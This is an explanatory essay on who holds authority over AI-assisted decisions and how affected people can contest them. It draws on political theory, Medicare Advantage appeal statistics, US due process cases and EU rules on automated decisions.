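# Who Can Contest AI-Assisted Decisions: Distributed and Concentrated Authority over Automated Outcomes

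## Authority over an automated decision and the ability to contest it

An AI-assisted decision is a decision about a person or group that software makes, or that a human makes relying on the software's output. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, give criminal sentencing, hiring, staff evaluation and loan applications as examples. In many cases the system has learned from records of past decisions and produces a prediction about a new case, often as a score. Some organisations let the software act on that prediction by itself, while others pass it to an employee, who decides. The term covers both because the person affected often cannot tell which happened, and because an employee who approves whatever the software produces adds very little to the decision.

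When an automated decision goes wrong, the person affected needs to know who had authority over it and how to get it changed. Both depend less on the software than on how the organisations involved have divided the decision-making.

### Four powers

Authority over a decision consists of four powers: setting the rule, applying it to a case, reviewing the result with the power to reverse it, and changing the rule for future cases. Setting the rule means choosing what information counts, how much weight it gets, and where the line between yes and no falls.

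With software, several organisations may share the power to set the rule. The provider, which builds the system, usually decides which inputs the model uses, and the deployer, which uses the system to make decisions, often picks the cut-off. The power to review a result is separate from the power to change the rule. A reviewer who may only check whether staff followed the rule will uphold every wrong result that the rule produces.

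Authority is concentrated when one body holds most of the four powers and the people affected have no independent body to turn to. It is distributed when different bodies hold the powers and can check or overrule one another.

Authority over a system can be concentrated even when many organisations use it. If a thousand benefit offices run one vendor's model, they all apply a rule that only the vendor set and can change. The local official may be experienced and sympathetic but still have nothing to decide. Distributing authority also requires that the organisations holding it can check one another. If the vendor sets the rule, the office applies it and neither can correct the other, the result can be an accountability gap, in which no party has to answer for a harm.

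Contestation is a demand, by one person or many, that a decision or the rule behind it be justified, reversed or changed. Contestability is the extent to which an arrangement lets well-founded demands succeed. The number of successful complaints is therefore a poor measure of contestability, because an office that grants every appeal to avoid trouble has a high success rate but no working way to tell good complaints from bad ones.

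People who agree that contestability matters do not agree on what it is. In 2019 the Australian government proposed an AI ethics framework with contestability as one of its eight principles. Lyons and colleagues analysed the 65 published submissions that touched on the idea, from companies, universities, public bodies and individuals. The submitters had no common view of what contestability is, but they agreed that its purpose is to protect individuals and expected it to need the same processes as a challenge to a human decision. Lyons and colleagues also distinguish contestability from what computer scientists call recourse, a narrower idea that means a person's ability to get a different answer from a model by changing some of their own details. For instance, a rejected borrower might learn that paying off one credit card would get the loan approved. That advice is useful if the refusal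 was correct, but it does not help a borrower whose file contains an error or who thinks the lending rule is wrong.

Most of this research treats contestability as a feature to design into a system. In *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice*, Hirsbrunner, Kleemann and Tahraoui focus more on what people do. They argue that a practice of contestation exists only where people know the procedures and tools for challenging a decision and are able to use them, which requires some basic understanding of how the technology works. An appeal button that nobody understands would not meet this standard, even if it satisfied a design checklist.

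### One refused application

Suppose a woman named Ruth applies for a flat. Three years ago a former landlord filed to evict her, and the court dismissed the case. The filing still appears in her record, and she is turned down because of it. Nobody has made a factual mistake, but Ruth objects that a dismissed case is no evidence of whether she will pay the rent, so the rule for screening applicants should not count it. The table shows her case under four hypothetical arrangements.

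| Arrangement | Who sets the rule | Who applies it | Who reviews the result | Who changes the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A landlord's own judgement | The landlord | The landlord | The landlord | The landlord |
| A state agency's software | The legislature, then the agency and its contractor | The agency, through the software | An independent tribunal | The legislature or the agency |
| One dominant platform | The platform | The platform | The platform's own appeals staff | The platform |
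| The same score for every landlord | The scoring company, apart from each landlord's cut-off | The company calculates, the landlord refuses | The company checks the data; nobody reviews the refusal | The scoring company |

The landlord who turns Ruth down on a hunch about people with court records holds all four powers. This authority is concentrated, and no outsider can demand a review unless the landlord has broken a law. But it covers only one building, and the owner across the street has a different rule or none.

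Ruth has no second agency to try when the state agency makes the decision, but she can complain to the tribunal or the legislature, which can each overrule the agency in different ways. She has a case before the tribunal only if its members may ask whether a dismissed filing belongs in the calculation at all. The software ran as designed, so a tribunal that may only check for that will find nothing wrong.

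The platform screens tenants for nearly every owner in the city. It wrote and applies the screening rule, and it employs the people who review Ruth's appeal against it. They might well be fair, but they are judging their own employer's rule, and when they turn her down she cannot appeal to anyone else.

In the market with a shared score, a thousand independent landlords each buy scores from one company and refuse anyone below a certain number. No law requires this, and each landlord is free to accept any applicant, so the arrangement resembles the case of the landlord who decided alone. But the landlord who refuses Ruth cannot explain her score, and the company that produced it does not decide whether to rent to her. The company will correct errors in her record, but the filing is real, so it finds none. If she applies to another of these landlords, they will see the same score. A later section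 discusses this condition, called algorithmic monoculture, in which many organisations make the same kind of decision with the same model or closely related ones.

### Leaving and objecting

Ruth's options in the four arrangements match a distinction from economics. Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* divides the responses of dissatisfied customers and members into exit (going elsewhere) and voice (objecting). Hirschman at first thought that exit generally carried no burden unless loyalty held a person back, whereas voice took time, effort and perhaps money. He later thought he had underrated voice in some situations, including those where the burden of speaking up becomes a benefit.

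Exit and voice also affect each other. A supplier pays more attention to a complaint from a customer who can leave, but customers who do leave stop complaining. Ruth can turn from the lone landlord to another easily enough that she will probably never object, so the landlord's rule stays in place for the next applicant with a dismissed case. At the agency she can only complain, and on the platform she can neither leave nor complain to anyone independent. With the shared score, she is formally free to leave, but leaving changes nothing.

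Hirschman's assumption of easy exit fits some purchases better than it fits housing. A shopper can try another brand next week, but for a tenant whose lease ends on Friday, each failed application uses up some of the little time she has left. Even a market with many different rules therefore gives tenants less protection than the number of landlords suggests.

### Answering to somebody

Voice achieves little unless somebody has to respond to it. Writing about the European Union in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens wanted a definition narrow enough to test whether an official or agency was accountable at all. He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

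Bovens kept possible consequences as the last element of accountability, although he knew that some scholars thought reporting, justifying and debating were enough. He reasoned that the possibility of sanctions, even if nobody ever imposes one, separates being held to account from merely handing over information. He chose the word "consequences" over "sanctions" to include bodies such as ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anyone but still get people redress. The consequences may also come from another body, as when an ombudsman's report leads parliament to put pressure on a minister.

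Transparency alone does not amount to accountability, because it need not involve scrutiny by any particular forum. The platform in Ruth's case could publish its whole screening rule and still be accountable to nobody. Consultation is not accountability either, in Bovens's terms. Asking tenants for their views before writing the rule may make the rule better and more legitimate, but it involves no judgement of what the platform later does.

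Bovens's definition of accountability is of limited help to Ruth, because the forum need not be open to the person whom the decision hurt. A forum can be a superior, a minister, a journalist, a court or an audit office. The housing agency could answer to its minister every month, face hard questions about its budget and waiting times, and still offer a refused tenant nothing. On his definition, I would say, accountability is a necessary part of contestability only where the affected person can initiate it.

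### Power that nobody can challenge

The political philosopher Philip Pettit considers power from the perspective of the person affected by it. In his republican tradition, a slave with a gentle owner is still unfree, because the owner could turn cruel tomorrow and nothing would prevent it. The arbitrary power is itself wrong, whether or not the owner uses it. Pettit's remedy is contestation. In a passage from his 1997 book *Republicanism*, quoted in Smith's *Republican Policing*, he writes that interference stops being arbitrary "only if I can effectively contest it" and make it answer to my interests and ideas.

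Pettit (2006), in *The Determinacy of Republican Policy*, defines arbitrary interference more exactly. Interference is arbitrary to the extent that nothing forces it to track the affected person's avowable interests, meaning those the person is ready to avow. A landlord who happens to treat every applicant well still has arbitrary power over them, because nothing forces the landlord to do so. When a private party interferes, the interests that count are those of the particular person, but when the state interferes, they are the interests that citizens avow in common. So the housing agency can refuse Ruth, and reject her challenge to the refusal, without dominating her, provided that citizens really control the rule and the procedure behind the decision.

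Pettit (2002), in *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain*, compares citizens to the editors of a newspaper. Through elections they act together as the author of policy, and through challenges they act separately as its editors, each able to argue "with some prospect of success" and to trigger an impartial ruling. Editors influence a writer even when they change nothing, because the writer anticipates their objections. Similarly, an agency that expects appeals will take more care over its refusals. A low number of appeals is therefore hard to interpret, because officials may be behaving well for fear of a challenge, or applicants may have learned that a challenge is hopeless.

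Smith's evidence from policing suggests that a landlord or platform should not rely on Ruth's signature on the application form as consent to the screening. In Los Angeles in 2006, police asked to search more than 30,000 cars, and drivers agreed over 98% of the time. Motorists in an Ohio study said they had agreed because they thought they had no choice. Smith concludes that the legitimacy of policing should rest on the public's means of challenging the police, and the argument also applies to a form that every applicant must sign.

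Pettit's theory is harder to apply to the shared score. Pettit and other republicans of his school hold that only agents can dominate, so a dominated person must have a master. But the scoring company refuses nobody, and no single landlord controls Ruth's prospects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) surveys other theorists, who hold that markets and social structures can themselves dominate. Republicans usually reply that structures only help some agents dominate others. Ruth's position is the same on either view, but the choice between them affects the remedy. A tribunal could hold the company accountable if it is the master, but if the market is, a ruling against one company may only send landlords to its competitor.

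### The case for concentrating authority

Scattered authority is not necessarily better. The lone landlord could have refused Ruth because of her accent and told her the flat was taken. When many landlords each follow their own hunches, there is no common rule to examine, and a prejudice that many of them share is hard to prove against any one of them. A single piece of software can be set up to treat the same inputs the same way. An inspector with access can test it on invented applicants, changing one detail at a time to see how the result changes, and a single fix then applies to everyone. Lyons and colleagues acknowledge consistency and objectivity among the potential benefits.

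The philosopher Frank Lovett gave this position a theoretical basis. In his earlier work, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, power is arbitrary when effective and commonly known rules do not reliably constrain it, and people can escape domination without having a say in those rules. He imagined a privileged group that agrees to write down its privileges and let independent judges enforce them. The subordinate groups benefit because they now know what to expect. Lovett accepted the awkward implication that even apartheid might stop being domination, though it would remain oppressive, if its officials kept strictly to explicit rules. Critics answer that a group which writes the rules alone still imposes its will on everyone else. Under such rules, Ruth would know why the platform refused her but would have no more influence over the reason than before.

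In *Depoliticizing Democracy*, Pettit (2004) argues for taking some decisions away from elected politicians. His examples include electoral boundaries, where politicians have an obvious interest in the result, and interest rates, which many countries leave to central banks. He would add criminal sentencing, where one horrific case can push policy towards harsher punishment regardless of the overall figures. The expert commissions he proposes would work under guidelines, have to justify their decisions, and remain under parliament's ultimate control. In terms of the four powers, they would set or apply a rule while another body kept the power to change it.

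The strongest arguments for concentrated authority are consistency and ease of inspection. Consistency is a reason to have one rule, but the rule's owner need not be the only judge of complaints about it. Ease of inspection counts for little if the owner can keep inspectors out. Under independent review, two tribunal members may weigh Ruth's dismissed case differently, and applicants with good advice will get further than those without it. These drawbacks are smaller if reviewers can send a faulty rule back for correction as well as reverse a single refusal, since the correction then reaches people who never complained.

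## The steps between a wrong decision and its correction

A right to independent review helps only the people whose cases get that far. Ruth, who lost a flat over a dismissed eviction case, would have to pass five steps to get her own refusal corrected, and a sixth before the next applicant gained anything:

1. She learns that somebody has decided against her. A letting agent who never calls back leaves her guessing.
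2. She understands the grounds well enough to answer them, which means knowing that the eviction filing counted against her.
3. She files a challenge with the right body before the deadline.
4. The challenge reaches a reviewer with the power and the information to reverse the refusal.
5. The reviewer does reverse it, and she gets the flat, or something as good, while she still needs it.
6. Whoever controls the screening rule corrects it, so that a dismissed case stops counting against other applicants.

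Suppose that the decision really is wrong. Write p₁ for the probability that the person learns of it, p₂ for the probability that someone who has learned of it also understands the grounds, and so on, so that each probability applies only to people who have passed all the earlier steps. The chance of a correction is then the product:

P(case corrected | decision wrong) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

Multiplying by p₆ gives the chance that the challenge also corrects the rule. The formula does not assume that the steps are independent. For instance, people often don't file when they expect to lose, which lowers p₃.

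If each of the five probabilities is 90%, the chance of a correction is 59%. If the probability of filing drops to 10% and the others stay at 90%, the chance of a correction falls to under 7%. Perfecting the other four steps would raise that chance only to 10%, because a product of probabilities can't exceed its smallest factor. An organisation can therefore hold excellent hearings and still correct few of its mistakes if few people file.

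### Medicare Advantage in 2024

US health insurance has unusually good figures on appeals. Medicare is the federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, and Medicare Advantage is the version run by private insurers, with 33 million members in 2024. Nearly all of these members need prior authorisation for some services, meaning the insurer must agree to cover a treatment before the patient receives it. Some insurers use AI in reviewing these requests, as a later section describes.

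Medicare Advantage insurers denied 4.1 million prior authorization requests in 2024, in full or in part, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis of the insurers' reports to the government by the health policy organisation KFF. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and the insurers at least partly reversed 80.7% of those they appealed. The insurers therefore reversed about 380,000 denials, or 9.3% of the total, at least partly. Nobody appealed about 3.6 million of the denials.

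The appeal rate covers notice, understanding and filing, while the reversal rate covers review and remedy. Most denials drop out before review. If the insurers had reversed every denial that was appealed, the share of all denials reversed would have risen only from 9.3% to 11.5%. Doubling the number of appeals at the same success rate would have raised it to 18.6%, although the additional appeals might well have been weaker.

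The pattern varies by type of care. The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) examined decisions that 19 insurers made in June 2024 about care after a hospital stay. Its report *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* covers skilled nursing facilities, which give short-term nursing and therapy. A companion report, *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, covers rehabilitation and long-term care hospitals. Patients appealed about a third of those denials, according to Henry's *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage*, an article for the American Medical Association, which campaigns against prior authorization. The last column below is the product of the two before it.

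| Denials | Appealed | Reversed on appeal | Reversed, as a share of all denials |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% |
| Kaiser's Medicare Advantage plans, 2024 | 1.6% | 51.0% | 0.8% |
| Skilled nursing facilities, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation, June 2024 | about a third | 43% | about 14% |
| Long-term care hospitals, June 2024 | about a third | 36% | about 12% |
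| Traditional Medicare, 2022 | 6.4% | 28.7% | 1.8% |

Patients won nearly every appeal over skilled nursing but fewer than half of those over rehabilitation. Rehabilitation patients appealed nearly twice as often, so the overall shares of denials overturned differ by only about three percentage points.

### Why the reversal rate is not the error rate

It is tempting to conclude that insurers get 81% of their denials wrong, or else 9%. The figures support neither conclusion. Treat every reversal as the correction of an error and every upheld denial as right, and let u be the unknown share of unappealed denials that were wrong. Then:

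share of all denials that were wrong = (0.115 × 0.807) + (0.885 × u)

If every unappealed denial was right, u is zero, about 9% of all denials were wrong, and appeals corrected all of the wrong ones. If unappealed denials were wrong as often as appealed ones, u is 0.807, about 81% of all denials were wrong, and appeals corrected 11.5% of the wrong ones.

The truth probably lies between these. Doctors have good reason to appeal mainly the strong cases, so the denials they appeal would be wrong more often than average. A reversal also may not mean that the insurer made a mistake. As KFF points out, the original request may have lacked a document that the doctor supplied later.

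A random sample avoids much of this problem because it includes denials nobody appealed. For HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*, auditors sampled 250 prior authorisation denials that 15 of the largest insurers issued in the first week of June 2019. Coding experts reviewed all the files, and physicians reviewed the medical records in some. The auditors estimated that 13% of denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules.

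In 2019 patients appealed 7.5% of denials and won a little over 80% of those appeals, so insurers reversed about 6% of all denials. Even if every reversal corrected a real error, appeals corrected slightly less than half of the wrong denials, and about one in thirteen unappealed denials was wrong. This calculation is rough because the audit covers one week and 15 insurers, while the appeal figures cover the whole market for a year. But it puts the 2019 error rate much nearer to 9% than to 81%. At a rate of 13%, the 4.1 million denials of 2024 would include more than 500,000 wrong ones.

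Insurers do not report which denials came from software and which from a person working unaided. The appeal figures therefore combine both kinds and cannot show whether automation makes wrong denials more or less common.

### The 2025 figures

New federal rules required insurers to publish their 2025 prior authorization results on their websites by March 2026. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) compiles the results from the largest companies. Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of standard, non-urgent requests and reversed 67% of the denials that people appealed. The reversal rate was 47% in Medicaid managed care, where private plans cover people on low incomes, and 43% in the Affordable Care Act marketplaces for individual insurance.

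The 2025 appeal figure leaves out urgent requests and covers six insurers with 69% of all members, so the drop from 80.7% to 67% does not show that Medicare appeals became harder to win. The rules also let insurers publish percentages without the underlying counts, so nobody can work out the 2025 equivalent of the 9.3%. Without those counts, readers also can't tell whether an insurer that reports a reversal rate of zero rejected every appeal or received none.

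Denial rates are misleading without the number of requests per member. In 2024, UnitedHealth denied 12.8% of Medicare Advantage requests and Elevance denied 4.2%, but Elevance handled three times as many requests per member, so both issued roughly 13 denials per 100 members.

Automatic outside review may explain part of the gap in reversals between the three markets. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. Medicaid managed care and the marketplaces have no such automatic medical review. KFF reports that the inspector general has suggested the prospect of outside review gives Medicare Advantage insurers a reason to look harder at the first appeal. A high reversal rate may therefore be partly a sign of effective oversight.

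### Why people do not appeal

Medicare's figures are totals for each insurer's contracts, so they do not show which patients appeal or why the others don't. Surveys of younger people with private insurance give some idea. The Commonwealth Fund's *How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect Americans* draws on a 2025 survey of 4,589 privately insured adults under 65. One in five said that in the past year an insurer had refused to cover care a doctor recommended for them or a relative.

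Only about half of those people appealed. Many of the others thought an appeal would make no difference, and many doubted they had the right to appeal or did not know whom to contact. In an earlier survey by the same foundation, 54% of people who had left a billing error unchallenged were unsure whether they were allowed to challenge it (Commonwealth Fund, 2024). This uncertainty was most common among people under 50, people with low or moderate incomes and Hispanic respondents.

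A clearer letter could help people who don't know that they can appeal or where to send the form. It would do less for those who expect to lose, and privately insured patients had some reason to expect that. Of those who challenged a prior authorisation denial, 30% got approval for the recommended care and a quarter for different care, while a third got nothing. Nearly 80% of those who had received an answer had waited at least two weeks for it. A Medicare Advantage patient whose case was similar to those that others appealed would usually be wrong to expect to lose.

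Appealing can also be harder on a patient than paying the bill. Participants in the foundation's focus groups said hospitals and clinics threatened to send their unpaid bills to debt collectors while insurers were still considering their appeals. Oscar, a man in his thirties, paid for laboratory tests that his insurer had refused to cover because he was busy and feared the debt might hurt his credit.

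Even persistent patients may have no independent reviewer with power over their case. Privately insured patients can take some denials to an outside reviewer whose decision binds the insurer, but federal regulations limit this to disputes about medical necessity. In one study that the Commonwealth Fund cites, medical necessity denials made up just 5% of all denials. For an administrative denial, p₄ at the independent stage is zero, however good the patient's argument.

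Fear and lack of legal knowledge also keep people from filing. Harvard CRCS's *Contestability on the Margins* asked people in marginalised communities in the United States and India about applying for public services and appealing refusals. They needed an explanation of a refusal in order to contest it, but an explanation was not enough, because some were afraid to challenge the authorities and some had no access to legal knowledge. Better explanations raise p₂ but may leave p₃ unchanged, which limits what the legal rights in the next section can achieve by themselves.

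### Whether an appeal makes a decision seem fair

An appeal route might matter even to people who never use it, if its existence makes the decision seem fairer. Early experiments have produced conflicting results on this. *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) reports a large online experiment on automated decisions to remove social media content. None of the several forms of appeal it tested made the decisions seem fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy than having no appeal, and none increased people's sense of control. In their written appeals, participants objected to the particular decision, but also to the purpose of moderation, the use of automation and the inconsistency of the whole system. A reviewer who can only restore or remove one post cannot address most of these objections.

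*Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023) reported a more favourable result. Its 267 participants read about Kim, a fictional customer whose loan application a bank's software had rejected. The researchers varied whether Kim received an explanation, whether a bank employee oversaw uncertain cases, and whether the loan was for a house or a holiday. Some participants read that Kim could not contest the decision. Others read that Kim could object and add information for the same system to reconsider, or could ask a new human reviewer to decide again.

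Both kinds of appeal made the procedure seem fairer, with no significant difference between them. Human oversight of the original decision had no detectable effect. Most of the improvement was in answers to a question about whether the decision could be corrected, which is close to asking whether an appeal exists. Participants still felt that Kim had little say. On a scale from −3 to 3, their average rating of Kim's voice was −1.84 without an appeal and −0.81 when Kim could object and add information.

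The two experiments' results may differ because of the setting, or because Vaccaro and colleagues had people write appeals while Yurrita and colleagues had them read about somebody else's options. Neither experiment measured whether appeals correct mistakes. Yurrita and colleagues' participants never learned what happened to an appeal, so a bank that rejected every appeal would have received the same fairness ratings as a bank that decided them well.

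### Correcting the case and correcting the rule

A successful appeal gets one patient into a nursing facility, but the next patient with the same condition still gets a denial unless somebody changes the criteria, the software or the training of the staff who apply them.

Medicare Advantage appeals show little sign of having this wider effect. Insurers reversed more than eight in ten appealed denials in every year from 2019 to 2024. If they had been learning from the reversals, they should have repeated fewer mistakes and the success rate should have fallen. Incomplete requests from doctors may partly explain why the rate stayed high, but insurers could ask for the missing documents before denying a request.

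Insurers also have a financial reason to leave things as they are. Medicare pays them a fixed amount per member, which HHS OIG identifies as a potential incentive to deny care. When patients appeal only 11.5% of denials, an insurer can grant every appeal and still save money on the denials that were not appealed.

The organisation that makes the mistakes may not be the one that corrects them. NaviHealth, a contractor owned by UnitedHealth Group, handled half of the skilled nursing requests in the inspector general's review and denied 14% of them. On appeal, insurers reversed 97% of naviHealth's denials. The inspector general questioned whether the insurers were training and supervising their contractors properly.

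A patient who appeals can show that one denial was wrong, but only someone with all the records can see a pattern across denials. For example, insurers and their contractors denied 40% of skilled nursing requests from people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11% for everyone else. The inspector general recommended that the agency in charge of Medicare investigate this difference and fix whatever in the first reviews was causing so many reversals. The agency did not clearly accept or reject the recommendations. In July 2026 a committee of the House of Representatives approved a bill to reform and monitor prior authorisation in Medicare Advantage.

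The audit of 2019 denials had more effect on the rules. It found that some insurers applied clinical criteria absent from Medicare's rules, such as demanding an X-ray before approving more advanced imaging. The auditors asked for new guidance on such criteria, and the inspector general's office recorded that request as fulfilled in September 2023. A federal rule that took effect that June bars Medicare Advantage insurers from using prior authorisation to make coverage more restrictive than traditional Medicare's, and it protects patients even if they would never have appealed.

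A reversal does not always require a new rule, because a sensible rule can still give the wrong answer in an unusual case. Repeated reversals for the same reason are better evidence of a faulty rule. Somebody has to record the reasons to find these repeats, and insurers do not have to publish any reasons under the 2025 reporting requirements.

### Tests of adequate contestation

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) proposes a standard that covers most of these steps. It calls for a way to challenge serious decisions that is easy to find and use, prompt review by an impartial body, and remedies that repair the outcome and help the institution learn. The affected person should also receive reasons, and both the remedy and the reasons should fit the publicly stated rules.

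The details guard against several ways an appeal can fail. Deadlines for the reviewer should be short and public, and silence should not count as a refusal. Reviewers need access to the record, including material about the model when the decision depends on it, and the company under review should not choose which cases they hear. So that individual cases can lead to changes in the rules, Abiri wants a public register of appeals, their outcomes and any resulting changes, along with petitions to amend the rules and periodic reviews of recurring complaints. Abiri warns that without such powers and visible results, an appeal becomes a performance that wins an organisation deference but changes little.

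Abiri's main concern is legitimacy, meaning whether people regard power as rightfully exercised, and the practical test starts with someone who is ready to object. Medicare Advantage would pass much of that test. Patients have a right of appeal, an independent body automatically reviews the denials that insurers uphold, and the government collects the results. Yet nearly nine in ten denials go unappealed. To learn how many of those were wrong, a regulator would have to check a random sample of them, as the inspector general's auditors did.

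## Legal rights to reasons and to a new decision

Many people who never appeal a refusal do not know why they were refused or whether they may object. The law can help by requiring the decision-maker to give reasons and entitling the person to a new decision. In the United States, the oldest source of such rights is the Constitution, which forbids the government from taking a person's liberty or property without due process. In practice, due process means notice, reasons and a fair hearing before or after a serious decision.

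Due process binds only public bodies. A state agency that stops paying a tenant's rent subsidy owes her a hearing, but a private landlord who rejects her rental application does not. People challenging a company's decision depend on statutes, which differ in what they require and who can enforce them.

### How much process is due

In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court set out how to decide what procedure a person is entitled to. George Eldridge received federal disability benefits. Officials reviewed a questionnaire he had completed and his doctors' reports, then wrote to him that his disability seemed to have ended. They considered his written reply and stopped the payments. He could have a full hearing afterwards, with back payments if he won, but he argued that the hearing should have come first.

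The Court weighed three factors:

1. what the person stands to lose;
2. the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and how far an extra safeguard would reduce it;
3. the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard.

Eldridge lost. The Court reasoned that disability benefits are not based on financial need, that the decisions rested mostly on routine medical reports, and that a hearing before every termination would be expensive. Justice Brennan, dissenting, pointed out that after the payments stopped, the Eldridges had lost their house to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession. At the time, it took more than a year after termination to get a decision from a hearing.

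The Court also had to interpret reversal rates, which were ambiguous in the same way as those in Medicare Advantage. One side cited a reversal rate of 58.6% among appealed decisions, and the other cited an overall rate of 3.3%. The Court thought the overall rate was relevant too, but it doubted that statistics alone could measure fairness, partly because claimants could add new evidence on appeal.

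The Court wrote no formula, but its reasoning roughly amounts to requiring a safeguard when:

reduction in the chance of error × harm from an error > cost of the safeguard

Software changes this comparison because a mistake in a formula can recur in every file, whereas a tired official's mistake affects only one. Disclosing the formula costs an agency about the same whether it has 40 recipients or 40,000, so the benefit of disclosure grows with the number of cases while the cost barely changes. *Mathews* also directs courts to focus on typical cases rather than rare exceptions, which suits a challenge to a formula.

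### Secret formulas in Idaho and Houston

Idaho's Medicaid programme used a formula to set care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. When many budgets fell, recipients sued in *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a class action covering about 4,000 people. The state refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret, until the court ordered it to. The recipients' lawyers then learned that the state had built the formula on about a third of its historical records, after discarding the rest because of entry errors and implausible values.

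A federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the state's notices to recipients had not adequately explained the cuts. In 2016 the trial court held that the formula was unconstitutional because it produced arbitrary results. Better notices alone would not have led to the second ruling, because even a clear letter about one person's budget would not have revealed the problems in the records used to set everyone's budget.

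The Houston school district rated teachers partly on scores that the software company SAS calculated from pupils' test results, and it used low scores as grounds for dismissal. SAS kept its method secret, even from the district. The teachers' union sued, and in 2017 a federal magistrate judge let its due process claim go to trial because teachers had no meaningful way to check that their scores were correct. The scores also depended on one another, so correcting one teacher's score could change those of others. The district would not recalculate a score on request, so a teacher who found an error had no remedy.

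The judge did not order SAS to publish its method. He reasoned that if a public employer relies on a secret formula that is incompatible with due process, the remedy is to end the policy and let the formula stay secret. The district settled later that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify.

The same ruling rejected the union's argument that the scores were too inaccurate to use. The Constitution lets governments use imprecise tools as long as they are rational, and the judge thought the scores met that low standard. The teachers therefore had a good claim to check the scores the rule produced, but a poor claim to be judged by a better rule.

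### Extending the right to private decisions

Neither ruling would have helped employees of a private company that used the same software. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue that the United States should create an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, that would also apply to private companies. American proposals at the time focused on system-wide measures such as audits and impact assessments. Kaminski and Urban want the individual right in addition to these measures, because a system can pass an audit and still make the wrong decision about a particular person.

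One objection to their proposal is its cost. Companies automate decisions largely to save money, and a hearing for everyone who objects could use up the savings. The cost would depend on how the right is designed. Kaminski and Urban classify existing designs by whether a law sets detailed rules or a general standard, and by whether it concentrates on procedure or also gives people substantive rights, meaning rights to a particular outcome. They illustrate the four resulting archetypes with existing laws.

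The US system for copyright complaints has detailed rules and is mainly procedural. If a platform removes a user's video, the user can send a counter-notice, and the platform then restores the video within a set number of days unless the complainant sues. The Fair Credit Billing Act combines detailed rules with substantive protection. A cardholder has 60 days to dispute a charge, and the card company has at most 90 days to resolve the dispute. Until it does, it may not collect the disputed amount or report it as overdue. Oscar, who paid for his laboratory tests because he feared for his credit record, had no such protection while he considered an appeal.

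The other two examples are European. The right to contest an automated decision is a general procedural standard with few details. The "right to be forgotten" gives people a substantive claim to have some search results about them removed, but leaves the search company to decide most requests by weighing privacy against the public's interest.

A general standard can cover situations that nobody foresaw, but the company interprets it first. With detailed rules, an ordinary person can tell when the company has missed a deadline. For a decision that a company repeats millions of times, detailed rules on filing and timing seem worth the loss of flexibility, even if deciding who is right still requires judgement.

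### Europe's right to contest

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, generally prohibits decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions when the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person has the right to human intervention, to express a view and to contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must provide suitable safeguards of its own.

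The word "solely" leaves a large gap, because an organisation can avoid Article 22 by having an employee make the decision. The next section covers how much that employee must do. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the gap in 2023, when it ruled in *SCHUFA* that a credit score is itself a decision if lenders rely heavily on it.

Article 22 does not define who must hear a challenge or when it should succeed. It does not mention explanations, but Article 15 gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. Scholars disagreed for years about how much information that meant.

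The Court answered in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet rated the customer's credit as too poor. The customer asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached that rating. The Court ruled that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data, in a form the person can understand. Neither a complex formula nor an account of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data about them would have changed the result.

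Dun & Bradstreet also invoked trade secrecy. The Court held that a company that considers the information secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides what the person may see. National law may not simply exclude trade secrets from access. The company therefore no longer makes the final decision about what to withhold, though CK could still receive less information than the authority has.

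In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a package to simplify digital regulation. The new wording would replace the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a list of when such decisions are allowed. It would also make clear that a company can treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the decision. People would keep the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision. This bill is separate from the one that delayed parts of the AI Act. The current Article 22 applies unless the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, both adopt the change.

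### Article 86 of the AI Act and its start date

The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation where a human makes the final decision. Article 86 applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, which covers uses such as hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. The article excludes systems for running critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision.

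Article 86 covers more decisions than Article 22 but gives weaker rights. If a bank employee refuses a loan after looking at a score, the decision may fall under Article 86 but not Article 22. The applicant then has a right to an explanation from the bank, but Article 86 itself gives no right to a second decision.

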